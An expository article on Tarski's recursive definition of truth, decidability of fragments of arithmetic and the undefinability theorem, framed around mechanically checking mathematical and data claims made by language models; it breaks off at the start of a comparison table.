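# Tarski's satisfaction classes and the mechanical checking of truth in AI model output

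## Tarski's recursive definition of truth

In 1933 the Polish logician Alfred Tarski published a recursive method for defining "true sentence" for a formal language. One rule covers the simplest formulas, and one more covers each way of building a larger formula from smaller ones, so a short list of rules determines the truth or falsity of infinitely many sentences. His definition remains standard in mathematical logic. Logicians later studied *satisfaction classes*, which are sets of formulas that obey Tarski's rules inside a model of arithmetic, even when the model contains "formulas" of infinite length.

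Tarski's rules also look like instructions for a program, because each one reduces a question about a long sentence to questions about its shorter parts, which computers do well. Such a program could help check the output of language models, which often produce mathematical statements and claims about code. A model trained to predict text learns first to produce sentences that look right. Suppose one outputs "every even number from 4 to 100 is the sum of two primes". This is plausible, but someone who wants to build on it needs to know whether it is true, preferably from a procedure that doesn't rely on the model.

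A procedure of this kind is a *truth checker*, which takes a sentence and returns "true", "false" or an abstention. A checker is *sound* if its verdicts are never wrong. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs on which it gives a verdict. Either property is easy to achieve without the other, since a program that always abstains is sound and a program that always answers "true" has complete coverage.

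How well a checker built on Tarski's rules can work depends on three questions that people often confuse: whether anyone can define truth for the language, whether a machine can compute truth under that definition, and whether the sentence the machine checks is the one the author meant. Tarski's own work is about the first question.

### A test for definitions of truth

Tarski began with a test that any definition would have to pass. He wanted to capture Aristotle's old formula, on which it is true "to say of what is that it is". Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, took "snow is white" as his example and argued that anyone who uses "true" in Aristotle's way has to accept the following:

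> "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

A *T-sentence* is an equivalence of the form "X is true if and only if p", where X names a sentence and p states it. It looks trivial mostly because English appears on both sides. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* gives an example with two languages: "Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white. The left side is about a string of German words, and the right side is about snow. Tarski made the same distinction by spelling out the name of the English sentence letter by letter (the first word is letters 19, 14, 15 and 23 of the alphabet). A program receives something similar, a string of characters rather than the snow it describes.

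Each T-sentence explains truth for a single sentence. A definition for a whole language is adequate, in Tarski's sense, when every T-sentence of the language follows from it. His 1933 monograph, *The Concept of Truth in Formalized Languages*, has a slightly stricter version under the name *Convention T*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006) gives it, one has to be able to prove from the definition

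- (a) every T-sentence of the language, and
- (b) that only sentences of the language are true.

If two definitions both yield "X is true if and only if p" for every sentence of a language, they agree on which sentences are true. Tarski concluded that these conditions uniquely determine which sentences the word "true" applies to. So for any language that has an adequate definition, a checker that disagrees with that definition on any sentence has made a mistake, whatever method it uses.

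The German example already involves two languages, and Tarski made this separation a rule. The *object language* is the language whose sentences are judged true or false, and the *metalanguage* is the language used to define truth for them. The metalanguage must contain the object language's sentences, or translations of them, to replace p. It also needs names for those sentences, to replace X, and logical words such as "if and only if". Defining truth for the metalanguage requires a further language, and the metalanguage then becomes the object language. Tarski imposed the rule because of the liar paradox, the contradiction that arises when a language can be used to call its own sentences untrue. The restriction applies to arithmetic too, since no formula of arithmetic defines truth for the whole of arithmetic.

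### Arithmetic as the object language

The basic symbols of the language of arithmetic are 0, S (for "the number after"), +, × and =. *Terms* are the expressions that stand for numbers. The symbol 0 and all variables (x, y, z and so on) are terms, and if s and t are terms, then so are S(t), (s + t) and (s × t). Ordinary numerals are abbreviations, so 2 is short for S(S(0)).

The simplest *formulas* are equations between terms, s = t. If F and G are formulas, so are ¬F ("not F"), (F ∧ G) ("F and G"), ∀x F ("for every x, F") and ∃x F ("there is an x such that F"). Everything else is shorthand. For example, "if F then G" abbreviates ¬(F ∧ ¬G), and x < y abbreviates ∃z (x + S(z) = y).

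None of these strings is true or false until someone specifies what it is about. The intended subject is the *standard model* of arithmetic, which consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with S, + and × standing for adding one, addition and multiplication. The usual axioms, Peano arithmetic, also hold in *nonstandard models*, which contain extra, infinitely large elements, but "true" without qualification means true in the standard model. Tarski insisted that signs must have meaning before the question of truth can arise. *Tarski's Convention T*, by Corcoran and Weber, quotes a passage from his 1933 monograph in which he set aside languages whose signs have no meaning and remarked that for them the problem of truth "is not even meaningful".

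Tarski's worked example in 1933 was the calculus of classes, a language with a single relation, "is included in", and variables that range over classes of individuals. Its only terms are variables, so it is simpler in this respect than arithmetic, which has terms of unlimited length that need their own rules.

### Why the recursion runs on satisfaction

Truth is easy to define for a language with finitely many sentences. In *Truth and Proof* (1969), Tarski imagined a fragment of English with exactly 1,000 sentences. Joining the T-sentences for all 1,000 with "and" gives a correct and adequate definition of truth for the fragment. This method fails for a language with infinitely many sentences, because nobody can write down an infinite conjunction.

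Recursion lets a finite definition of truth cover the infinitely many sentences that can be built with words like "not" and "and". Speaks (2005), in *Tarski's theory of truth*, starts with 100 basic sentences and adds these two words. Two rules cover all the new sentences: ¬A is true if and only if A is not true, and A ∧ B is true if and only if A is true and B is true. This works because the parts of each compound sentence are themselves sentences with truth values.

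The pattern does not work for quantified sentences such as ∃x (x + x = 6). Removing the quantifier leaves x + x = 6, where x is a *free variable*, one that no quantifier governs. This formula holds of 3 and fails of every other number, but it is not a sentence and is neither true nor false by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions*, Tarski took a detour because one cannot define the truth of "for all x, G" from the truth of G when G has no truth value.

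In arithmetic, we can count the sentence "for some x, x + x = 6" as true if one of its instances, 0 + 0 = 6, 1 + 1 = 6, 2 + 2 = 6 and so on, is true. This works because every number has a numeral. Speaks raises the same idea and objects that a language does not in general have a name for every object in its domain. The real numbers, for example, outnumber the finite strings of symbols that could name them. Tarski wanted a method that did not depend on names, and in 1944 he wrote that he knew of no general recursion on sentences alone.

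His solution was to keep the free variable and give it an object. An *assignment* is a function that gives every variable a number. *Satisfaction* is the relation that holds between an assignment and a formula when the formula holds of the assigned numbers. An assignment that gives 3 to x satisfies x + x = 6, and one that gives 4 to x does not. (Tarski in 1933 used infinite sequences of objects, with the kth object going to the kth variable. The difference is one of bookkeeping.)

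Unlike truth, satisfaction can be determined for a compound formula from which assignments satisfy its immediate parts and which construction joined them. A rule of this form is a *compositional clause*. Whether the 1933 definition deserves the name is mildly disputed, though the dispute doesn't affect how the clauses are used. The definition covers one assignment at a time, without referring to the whole class of assignments that satisfy a formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tarski himself preferred in conversation not to call it compositional.

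### The clauses

Let a be an assignment. Then val(t, a) is the number that the term t stands for under a, and a ⊨ F means "a satisfies F". The assignment a[x↦n] gives the number n to x and otherwise agrees with a.

| Expression | Clause in symbols | Clause in words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | val(0, a) = 0 | The symbol 0 stands for zero. |
| x | val(x, a) = a(x) | A variable stands for the number that a gives it. |
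| S(t) | val(S(t), a) = val(t, a) + 1 | Find the number for t and add one. |
| s + t | val(s + t, a) = val(s, a) + val(t, a) | Find both numbers and add them. |
| s × t | val(s × t, a) = val(s, a) × val(t, a) | Find both numbers and multiply them. |
| s = t | a ⊨ s = t iff val(s, a) = val(t, a) | The two terms stand for the same number. |
| ¬F | a ⊨ ¬F iff not a ⊨ F | The assignment does not satisfy F. |
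| F ∧ G | a ⊨ F ∧ G iff a ⊨ F and a ⊨ G | The assignment satisfies both parts. |
| ∀x F | a ⊨ ∀x F iff a[x↦n] ⊨ F for every number n | F holds whatever number x receives, the other variables staying as they are. |
| ∃x F | a ⊨ ∃x F iff a[x↦n] ⊨ F for some number n | F holds for at least one choice of x, the other variables staying as they are. |

The first five rows deal with terms, and Speaks illustrates their pattern with "the mother of". One can repeat that phrase without limit (the mother of the mother of Bob), so no finite list of names can cover all the results, but a list of basic names plus one rule for the phrase can. In the rows for + and ×, the sign on the left of the equation is a symbol in the object language, while the sign on the right stands for the operation on numbers.

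Truth then takes one more line: **a sentence is true if and only if every assignment satisfies it, and false otherwise.**

A sentence is true if every assignment satisfies it, but checking one assignment is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with cities. Whether a pair of cities satisfies "x is a larger city than y" depends on both members, while only the first matters for "x is a larger city than Chicago". "London is a larger city than Manchester" has no free variables, so either every assignment satisfies it or none does. A program can therefore start with any assignment, including an empty one, and fill in values as it meets quantifiers.

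The definition needs the word "sentence" because every assignment satisfies x = x, which has a free variable and so is not a sentence. Part (b) of Convention T excludes such formulas. Corcoran and Weber find it puzzling that Tarski called (b) "not essential" right after stating the convention, since his official definition of truth includes the requirement.

The clauses let us derive a T-sentence for ∃x (x + x = 6). By the definition of truth, ∃x (x + x = 6) is true if and only if every assignment a satisfies it. By the clause for ∃, that holds if and only if, for every a, there is a number n such that a[x↦n] satisfies x + x = 6. By the clauses for equations and terms, a[x↦n] satisfies the equation if and only if n + n = 6. This condition does not depend on a, so ∃x (x + x = 6) is true if and only if some number added to itself gives 6. The right side of this T-sentence does not contain "true",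 "satisfies" or the name of any formula.

The definition of truth is not circular, although its clause for ∧ uses the word "and", which logic textbooks explain by saying when a sentence containing it is true. Tarski had met this objection and dismissed it. A definition is circular only if it uses the term it defines, or another term that depends on it, and a system of logic takes "and" as basic or defines it through other connectives, never through "true". Similarly, in an evaluator written in Python, the formula is data, and the right-hand side of the clause uses Python's own `and`.

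The clauses explain satisfaction for long formulas in terms of satisfaction for shorter ones, so they do not by themselves give an explicit definition, in which "satisfies" would appear on one side only. The standard remedy, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to call any relation between assignments and formulas a satisfaction relation if it obeys all the clauses, and then to prove that exactly one such relation exists. Uniqueness follows by induction, because two relations that obey the clauses agree on every equation, and if they agree on the parts of a formula, they agree on the formula. One can then define "a satisfies F" as "some satisfaction relation holds between a and F". This definition requires a metalanguage that can quantify over relations between assignments and formulas, which in turn requires set theory or higher-order logic.

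### The recursion as an algorithm

Consider the sentence "for every x below 3 there is a y below 3 with x + y = 2", in symbols ∀x<3 ∃y<3 (x + y = 2). The phrase "for every x below 3" abbreviates "for every x, if x < 3, then". The clause for ∀ covers all numbers, but the conditional is automatically true when x is 3 or more, so only 0, 1 and 2 need checking. The same three values are enough for y, because the sentence requires a y below 3. Each quantifier becomes a loop over three values, and the innermost step checks an equation.

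Trying y in the order 0, 1, 2, the procedure runs like this:

- For x = 0 it finds that 0 + 0 = 2 and 0 + 1 = 2 are false and that 0 + 2 = 2 is true.
- For x = 1 it finds that 1 + 0 = 2 is false and that 1 + 1 = 2 is true.
- For x = 2 it finds at once that 2 + 0 = 2 is true.

The procedure found a y for every x, so the sentence is true. It checked six of the nine possible equations because, for each x, it stopped at the first y that made the equation true.

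Swapping the quantifiers gives "there is a y below 3 such that for every x below 3, x + y = 2", or ∃y<3 ∀x<3 (x + y = 2). This time a single y has to work for all three values of x.

- For y = 0 the first equation, 0 + 0 = 2, is false, and the procedure discards this y.
- For y = 1 the first equation, 0 + 1 = 2, is false as well.
- For y = 2 the equation 0 + 2 = 2 is true, but 1 + 2 = 2 is false.

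Checking four equations rules out every candidate, so the sentence is false. The two sentences contain the same equation and the same bounds, so a reader who goes by general plausibility could easily mistake one for the other. The recursion avoids this mistake because its loops follow the order of the quantifiers.

Without the bounds, a program that simply follows the clauses may run forever. "For every x there is a y with x + y = 2" is false in the standard model, because no y works for x = 3. The program finds a y for x = 0, 1 and 2, but for x = 3 it tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, so it never reports that the sentence is false. The sentence is still not true under the definition, because whether a sentence has a truth value does not depend on whether a machine can evaluate it.

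In 1969 Tarski wrote that a definition of truth provides no "workable criterion" for deciding whether particular sentences are true, and that it was not designed to. He gave the example of the theorem that the three bisectors of a triangle meet in one point. By the definition, this sentence is true if the bisectors always meet in one point and false if they sometimes don't, but it takes geometry to find out which is the case. Tarski also found an algorithm that decides every elementary sentence about the real numbers, but it relies on particular facts about the reals, and the truth definition alone would not have provided it.

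### Five conditions on the language

The recursive definition looks simple for arithmetic, so it is easy to overlook how much it depends on the language. Its clauses work only if the language has all of the following properties:

1. A fixed grammar. The outermost construction of a formula determines which clause applies, so some rule has to identify sentences and their parts by shape alone.
2. One reading per sentence. "There is a y below 3 with x + y = 2 for every x below 3" could express either of the two formulas above, and they have opposite truth values.
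3. A fixed interpretation of the basic words. Every verdict in arithmetic comes down to equations, and an equation has no truth value unless its symbols stand for the same things each time they occur.
4. A compositional clause for every construction. One construction without a clause blocks every sentence that contains it, however simple the rest of the sentence is.
5. No truth predicate for the language itself. The clauses always move from a formula to a shorter one, whereas the word "true" can lead to a longer sentence or back to the same one, and the liar paradox is the worst case.

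*Truth and Proof* contains most of these requirements, though not as a list of five. Tarski required a complete vocabulary and exact rules for forming sentences. He also required that an expression's function and meaning depend only on its form, so he excluded "this" and "here", because a sentence containing them can be true in one place and false in another. The requirement of one clause per construction follows from the recursion itself.

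Some failures of these conditions harm a checker more than others. If a clause is missing, a carefully written program detects the gap and returns no verdict, so the checker covers fewer sentences. An ambiguous sentence or a word that shifts its meaning is more dangerous, because the program may evaluate one interpretation and return a definite verdict on something the author never claimed, and nothing in the computation would reveal the error.

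### Languages of specified structure

Tarski's 1933 monograph provided a method for defining truth that one applies afresh to each formal language of a suitable kind. Tarski never presented it as a definition of truth for English or Polish, and he set everyday language aside early in the monograph. Koreň (2011), in *Truth and Meaning*, gives two reasons for this: everyday language can express everything, including facts about its own sentences, and its logical structure is imprecise. In a passage that Speaks quotes from the monograph, Tarski identified this ability to express everything as the probable source of the paradoxes about truth.

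In 1944 Tarski wrote that the problem of defining truth "can be solved in a rigorous way only for those languages" whose structure is exactly specified. Such a language has explicit rules for which expressions are meaningful, which terms are basic, how definitions introduce new terms, which expressions are sentences, and when one may assert them. The only examples he knew were the formalized languages of deductive logic, in which these rules refer only to the form of expressions. He thought a language could also have an exact structure if whether one may assert a sentence depended partly on facts outside language, and he hoped somebody would construct one rich enough for a branch of empirical science.

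Tarski thought the problem of defining truth was vague for spoken languages and that any solution would be approximate. His approximation was to replace the natural language, or the part of it that matters, with a language of exact structure that diverges from the original "as little as possible", and to define truth for that language.

In 1969 Tarski wrote that the only formalized languages of real interest are fragments of natural languages, or languages that can be adequately translated into natural languages. Much mathematical English is close to being such a fragment, and the sentence about even numbers and primes translates into the language of arithmetic with little trouble. Once a person or program has replaced the model's English sentence with a formula, the clauses of Tarski's definition fix the formula's truth value exactly. The clauses do not cover the translation from English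 to the formula. Tarski wanted the formal language to differ from the natural one "as little as possible", but he gave no way to measure the difference.

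## Which parts of arithmetic a machine can evaluate

Tarski's clauses give every sentence of arithmetic a truth value, but a program that follows them may run forever. A set of sentences is *decidable* if one program, given any sentence from the set, always stops and reports the correct truth value. The term is only useful for infinite sets, because every finite set is decidable, even if nobody knows which program is correct. For example, nobody has proved or refuted Goldbach's conjecture, which claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The set containing only this sentence is still decidable, because either the program that prints "true" or the program that prints "false" gives the right answer.

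For the recursion to work as a decision procedure, a language has to meet two requirements beyond the five conditions:

- A program can decide the simplest formulas.
- For every quantifier, a program can either search the whole range or eliminate the quantifier without a search.

Arithmetic meets the first requirement because a program can calculate both sides of an equation between numbers and compare them. Some other languages don't. Suppose two programs each print closer and closer approximations to a real number. If the two numbers differ, comparing the approximations will eventually show it, but if they are equal, no finite number of comparisons can confirm it.

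Arithmetic as a whole fails the second requirement, though large parts of it pass.

### Sentences without unbounded quantifiers

The easiest sentences to evaluate contain no quantifiers, such as "17 × 23 = 391 and 391 + 9 = 400". Evaluating them takes little computation, because a product has at most as many digits as its two factors together, so no intermediate result is much longer than the sentence. If a sign for exponentiation were added, a short sentence could produce a very long result. The value of 9^(9^9), for example, has about 370 million digits.

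A program can use loops to evaluate any sentence whose quantifiers all have bounds. For example, it can check the claim that every even number from 4 to 100 is the sum of two primes. "p is prime" abbreviates "p is greater than 1, and no two numbers below p have the product p", which adds only bounded quantifiers. The program goes through the 49 even numbers and finds a pair of primes for each, from 4 = 2 + 2 to 100 = 3 + 97, so the claim is true.

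Replacing 100 with 2^100 makes the sentence only 28 digits longer in decimal, but it now covers about 6 × 10^29 even numbers. A machine that checked 10^18 of them every second would need some 20,000 years. (Searches have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture up to about 4 × 10^18.) Nested quantifiers add to the work, since k quantifiers with the same bound b can require b^k checks. Truth is decidable for all sentences with only bounded quantifiers, but a checker with a time limit will have to return no verdict on many of them.

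Some statements about a huge range of numbers can be settled without checking each number. For example, x + 0 = x for every x below 2^100, for a reason that doesn't depend on the bound. But the recursion can only evaluate such a statement by trying the values one by one.

### Queries over a finite table

Language models also make claims about data, such as a table of a company's records. The objects in the table form a finite list, and Tarski's clauses apply with the table in place of the standard model. The relevant language is *first-order logic*, whose quantifiers range over individual objects and not over sets of them. Siebertz and Vigny (2024) describe it in *Advances in Algorithmic Meta Theorems* as the logical core of SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

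Suppose a database lists three suppliers, Acme, Birch and Cole, and three shipments: bolts from Acme, nuts from Acme and bolts from Cole. A model summarizes the data as "every supplier has shipped something". In symbols, this is ∀s (Supplier(s) → ∃p Shipment(s, p)), where → means "if ... then". SQL has no general "for every", so the query looks for counterexamples:

```sql
SELECT name FROM supplier
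WHERE NOT EXISTS
  (SELECT * FROM shipment
   WHERE shipment.supplier = supplier.name);
```

The database returns Birch, so the claim is false. An empty result would have meant that it was true. This verdict applies to the table, and the claim may still be true of the company if someone forgot to enter Birch's shipments. SQL also marks missing values as NULL and treats a comparison with NULL as neither true nor false, which Tarski's clauses do not allow.

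A direct evaluation uses little memory but can take a long time. With five nested quantifiers over 1,000 objects, a program only has to remember the current value of five variables, about 50 bits in all, but it may have to try 10^15 combinations. In general, Siebertz and Vigny give a time bound of n^O(|φ|) for n objects and a formula of length |φ|. They add that no algorithm can bring the exponent substantially below the length of the formula if the exponential time hypothesis is correct. (This is a widely held conjecture about how hard it is to satisfy a logical formula.)

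The difficulty of evaluating a formula depends on whether the formula varies or only the table does. If the formula stays fixed and the table grows, the problem is in AC⁰, a class of problems that parallel circuits solve in a constant number of steps. If both vary, the problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, and the known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. The problem is PSPACE-complete even for a table with two objects. Each variable then has two possible values, so 50 nested quantifiers give 2^50 combinations, about as many as in the previous example. Asking the same few questions about a growing database should therefore remain manageable, but a long formula generated by a model could take a very long time to evaluate even over a tiny table.

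First-order logic also cannot express some ordinary claims about data, including general comparisons of quantity, such as "more than half of the suppliers are late", and connectedness, as in "every server can reach every other through some chain of links". Database languages add counting and recursion to handle such claims, and a checker needs a clause for each.

All of this concerns a particular table. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it holds in *every* finite table with a given layout. A checker can therefore test whether two queries give the same result on a particular database, but no checker can decide for every pair of queries whether they always give the same result.

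### Eliminating quantifiers over infinite ranges

Some languages with infinite ranges are decidable too. The best-known example is *Presburger arithmetic*, which has addition and order but no multiplication of variables. *Measuring the Complexity of Countable Presburger Models* (2026) recounts that Mojżesz Presburger, at Tarski's suggestion, proved it decidable by *quantifier elimination*. This method replaces ∃x F, where F has no quantifiers, with an equivalent quantifier-free formula. A program works outward from the innermost quantifier, treating "for every x, F" as "there is no x for which F fails". Eventually no variables remain, and the program can calculate whether the statement is true.

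Presburger had to add a symbol to the language for divisibility by each fixed number. For example, "there is an x with x + x = y" means that y is even, which addition and order cannot express without a quantifier.

Take the claim that 3-cent and 5-cent stamps can make up any postage of 8 cents or more. In symbols, it is ∀n (n ≥ 8 → ∃b ∃a (3a + 5b = n)), where a and b count the stamps and 3a is short for a + a + a. A program can eliminate the three quantifiers as follows:

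1. A suitable a exists exactly when n − 5b is at least 0 and divisible by 3. This leaves "there is a b with 5b ≤ n such that 3 divides n − 5b".
2. Whether 3 divides n − 5b depends only on the remainder of b after division by 3, and a smaller b makes 5b ≤ n easier to satisfy. It is therefore enough to try 0, 1 and 2. This leaves "3 divides n, or n ≥ 5 and 3 divides n − 5, or n ≥ 10 and 3 divides n − 10".
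3. If n is at least 10, both inequalities hold. The numbers n, n − 5 and n − 10 leave three different remainders after division by 3, so one of them is divisible by 3. Only 8 and 9 remain to be checked, and 3 divides both 8 − 5 and 9.

The claim is true, and a few finite checks have settled infinitely many cases. The same formula shows that 7 cents is impossible.

*On existential Büchi arithmetic in two coprime bases* (2026) describes a later method that uses finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and are always in one of finitely many states. To check x + y = z, an automaton reads the binary digits of all three numbers from right to left, and its state only has to record whether it is carrying a 1. A program can combine such automata into one for any formula of Presburger arithmetic, then test whether that automaton accepts any input.

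Both methods take extremely long in the worst case. As *Bounds on the Automata Size for Presburger Arithmetic* recounts, Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin showed in 1974 that every decision procedure, even one that may guess, needs at least doubly exponential time for some sentences. Doubly exponential time grows like 2^(2^(cn)), where n is the length of the sentence and c is a constant. When cn is 10, this number has 309 digits. In 1978 Derek Oppen showed that David Cooper's quantifier elimination procedure takes at most triply exponential time. *On Presburger arithmetic extended with non-unary counting quantifiers* (2022) describes this as the best known time bound for an ordinary deterministic machine, and the paper's automata-based procedure matches it.

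Short claims are usually much easier to evaluate than these bounds suggest. Most of the computing time comes from *alternations*, the places where a sentence switches between "for every" and "there is", and the claim about stamps has one. According to *Subclasses of Presburger Arithmetic and the Weak EXP Hierarchy* (2014), fixing the number of alternations removes roughly one exponential, and fixing the number of variables as well reduces the time much further. The algorithms are also still improving. *An efficient quantifier elimination procedure for Presburger arithmetic* (Haase, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) shows how to eliminate a block of "there is" quantifiers in singly exponential time. All earlier procedures needed doubly exponential time for this, and a published claim that nothing faster was possible was wrong.

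Tarski's algorithm for the real numbers also works by quantifier elimination, in a language that includes multiplication. In school algebra, for example, "some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, in which x no longer appears. The algorithm eliminates quantified variables from every formula built from +, ×, = and <. It can therefore decide a claim such as "x² + 1 ≥ 2x for every real x", which is true because the difference between the two sides is (x − 1)².

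Deciding whether statements about the real numbers are true also takes a lot of computation. Fischer and Rabin proved an exponential lower bound even for statements that use only addition. George Collins published a method in 1975 that takes doubly exponential time in the number of variables, and James Davenport and Joos Heintz later showed that any method of quantifier elimination has such growth in the worst case.

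A machine can decide every first-order statement about addition and multiplication of real numbers, but not every such statement about natural numbers. This is because no formula in the language of real algebra defines the set of whole numbers, so the language cannot express questions about primes or whole-number solutions. The choice of numbers can also change whether a statement is true. "Some x satisfies x × x = 2" is true of the real numbers and false of the natural numbers, so a checker has to know which numbers a claim is about.

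*On existential Büchi arithmetic in two coprime bases* presents Presburger's result for the natural numbers as the attainable part of David Hilbert's aim of finding an effective way to establish the truth of any arithmetical statement. In 1936 Alonzo Church showed that arithmetic with both addition and multiplication is undecidable. Adding only squaring to Presburger arithmetic also makes it undecidable, because (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy allows a formula to define the product xy. *Decidability of Extensions of Presburger Arithmetic by Hardy Field Functions* (2025) finds that adding almost any function that grows like a polynomial has the same effect.

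### Claims that a search can settle in one direction

A checker can still be useful on sentences with multiplication and unbounded quantifiers, even though no algorithm can decide all of them. Many of these sentences are either easy to confirm if true or easy to refute if false, but not both.

Consider "there are numbers x, y and z with y³ + z³ = x³ + 42". For decades searches found no solution, which did not show that the claim was false. Then in 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found one:

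- x = 80,538,738,812,075,974
- y = 80,435,758,145,817,515
- z = 12,602,123,297,335,631

Finding these numbers took an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can check them almost instantly. Numbers that make an existential claim true are called *witnesses*. A sound checker can accept a witness from any source, including the model that made the claim, because the checker evaluates the equation itself.

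If an existential claim is false, a search for a witness never ends. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. So no algorithm can compute, for every equation, how far to search before concluding that there is no solution, since searching that far would settle whether one exists.

One counterexample refutes a universal claim, but no number of successful cases confirms it. A model might well output "n² + n + 41 is prime for every n" as a fact, and the formula does give a prime for every n from 0 to 39. At n = 40, however, it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Goldbach's conjecture remains unproved despite all the cases confirmed so far.

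The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeros of a function closely connected with the prime numbers, also has this form. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to an inequality about the sum of the divisors of n that must hold for every n from 1 upward. Checking values of n could never have confirmed the hypothesis, so settling it took a proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released one on November 20, 2026, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

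When a sentence mixes quantifiers, a machine may be unable to prove it with a single witness or refute it with a counterexample it can check. "There are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime" means that for every n there is such a p greater than n. A witness p settles the claim only for a particular n. A counterexample would be an n beyond which no such pair exists, and checking that would take another infinite search.

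### Truth predicates for limited complexity

Logicians classify sentences by their unbounded quantifiers. Below, F always stands for a formula whose quantifiers are all bounded.

- Σ₁: "there is an x such that F", as in the claim about cubes.
- Π₁: "for every x, F", as in Goldbach's conjecture.
- Σ₂: "there is an x such that for every y, F".
- Π₂: "for every x there is a y such that F", as in the claim about pairs of primes.

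The pattern continues with Σ₃, Π₃ and so on. Several quantifiers of the same kind in a row count as one. Every sentence of arithmetic fits somewhere in this hierarchy after some rearrangement.

For each of these levels, there is an arithmetical formula, called a *partial truth predicate*, that defines truth for the sentences of that level. The formula applies to numbers, so each sentence first needs a number, called its *Gödel number* or code. We write ⌜F⌝ for the code of F.

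A program can evaluate any arithmetic sentence that has no unbounded quantifiers. It can record its work as a list in which every entry gives the truth value of some part of the sentence and follows from earlier entries by Tarski's clauses. A single number can encode the whole list. Arithmetic can therefore express "the sentence with code x is true" as "some number encodes a correct list that ends by marking that sentence as true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) mentions two predicates of this kind, one for the simplest sentences and one for all sentences without quantifiers.

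Call the resulting formula Tr₀. The higher levels each take one more step:

- "There is an x such that F(x)" is a true Σ₁ sentence if and only if there is a number n for which Tr₀ holds of ⌜F(n)⌝.
- "For every x, F(x)" is a true Π₁ sentence if and only if Tr₀ holds of ⌜F(n)⌝ for every number n.
- "There is an x such that for every y, F(x, y)" is a true Σ₂ sentence if and only if there is an n for which the Π₁ predicate holds of ⌜for every y, F(n, y)⌝.

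Tr₀ is decidable, since a program can carry out the evaluation. The truth predicate for Σ₁ is undecidable, because a program that decided it could tell whether any polynomial equation has an integer solution, which Matiyasevich ruled out, and whether any given program halts. The same goes for Π₁ and every level above, so arithmetic can define truth at infinitely many levels where no machine can compute it. Given enough time, a machine can confirm every true Σ₁ sentence and refute every false Π₁ sentence. From Σ₂ upward, neither is possible in general.

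### The undefinability theorem

Each new level adds a quantifier to the truth predicate, so this construction never produces a single formula that covers all levels. Tarski's *undefinability theorem* shows that no other construction does either, because **no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the codes of the true sentences of arithmetic.** Kurt Gödel had found the same result in 1930 and described it in a letter to John von Neumann, but did not publish it.

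The usual proof rests on the *diagonal lemma*. For every formula Ψ(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence θ such that

> θ is true if and only if Ψ(⌜θ⌝) is true.

*Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (Salehi, 2020) collects complaints from logicians that the proof of the diagonal lemma looks like a magic trick, but the proof is short. Let d be the operation that takes the code of a formula A(x) and returns the code of A(⌜A⌝), the sentence formed by replacing x with the formula's own code. This is mechanical editing of text, so arithmetic can express it. Now let B(x) be the formula "Ψ holds of d(x)", and let θ be B(⌜B⌝). By the definition of B, θ is true if and only if Ψ holds of d(⌜B⌝). Since d(⌜B⌝) is the code of θ, θ is true if and only if Ψ holds of θ's own code.

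With the lemma in hand, the theorem takes four steps:

1. Suppose that some formula Γ(x) defines truth. Then for every sentence θ, Γ(⌜θ⌝) is true if and only if θ is true.
2. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula ¬Γ(x). This gives a sentence λ that is true if and only if Γ(⌜λ⌝) is not true.
3. By step 1, Γ(⌜λ⌝) is true if and only if λ is true.
4. So λ is true if and only if λ is not true. This is a contradiction, and Γ cannot exist.

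The sentence λ is a version of the liar paradox, but here nothing paradoxical remains, because the assumption that Γ exists is simply false.

Readers who distrust the trick may prefer another proof that Salehi presents, which compares how fast functions grow. Given a number x, consider every formula with two free variables whose code is at most x. If the formula holds of x and some number z, note the smallest such z. Let F(x) be one more than the largest number noted. If arithmetic can define a function, F(x) is larger than that function's value at x once x reaches the code of the defining formula. If arithmetic could define truth, it could express "the formula with code α holds of x and z", and F would be definable. F(x) would then be larger than itself for large enough x, which is impossible. Salehi notes that one can debate whether proofs like this avoid circularity. Salehi also shows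 that the version of the diagonal lemma above is equivalent to Tarski's theorem.

The theorem implies that no program can decide the truth of every sentence of arithmetic. Any set of numbers that a program can decide has an arithmetical formula that defines it. If a program could decide all of arithmetic, some formula would therefore define arithmetical truth, and no such formula exists. Any sound checker must then fail to give a verdict on infinitely many sentences of arithmetic, because if it missed only finitely many, a programmer could in principle add a list of the correct answers. Adding axioms does not help. According to *Measuring the Complexity of Countable Presburger Models*, no list of axioms that a program can recognize yields exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. A program can recognize the axioms of Peano arithmetic, but they leave some sentences neither proved nor refuted.

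The theorem still allows a perfect checker for a decidable fragment, and it is consistent with the partial truth predicates. If we repeat the proof with the predicate for Σ₁, the lemma gives a sentence λ that is true if and only if the predicate does not hold of its code ⌜λ⌝. But λ begins with a negation and is not a Σ₁ sentence, so the predicate does not hold of ⌜λ⌝. Therefore λ is true, and no contradiction follows. The sentence constructed this way always lies outside the fragment that the predicate covers.

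The theorem also does not conflict with Tarski's own definition of truth, as *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) states explicitly. That definition requires only a metalanguage richer than arithmetic, such as second-order arithmetic, which can also quantify over sets of numbers.

### The fragments compared

| Fragment | Decidable? | Cost | Example of a model's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
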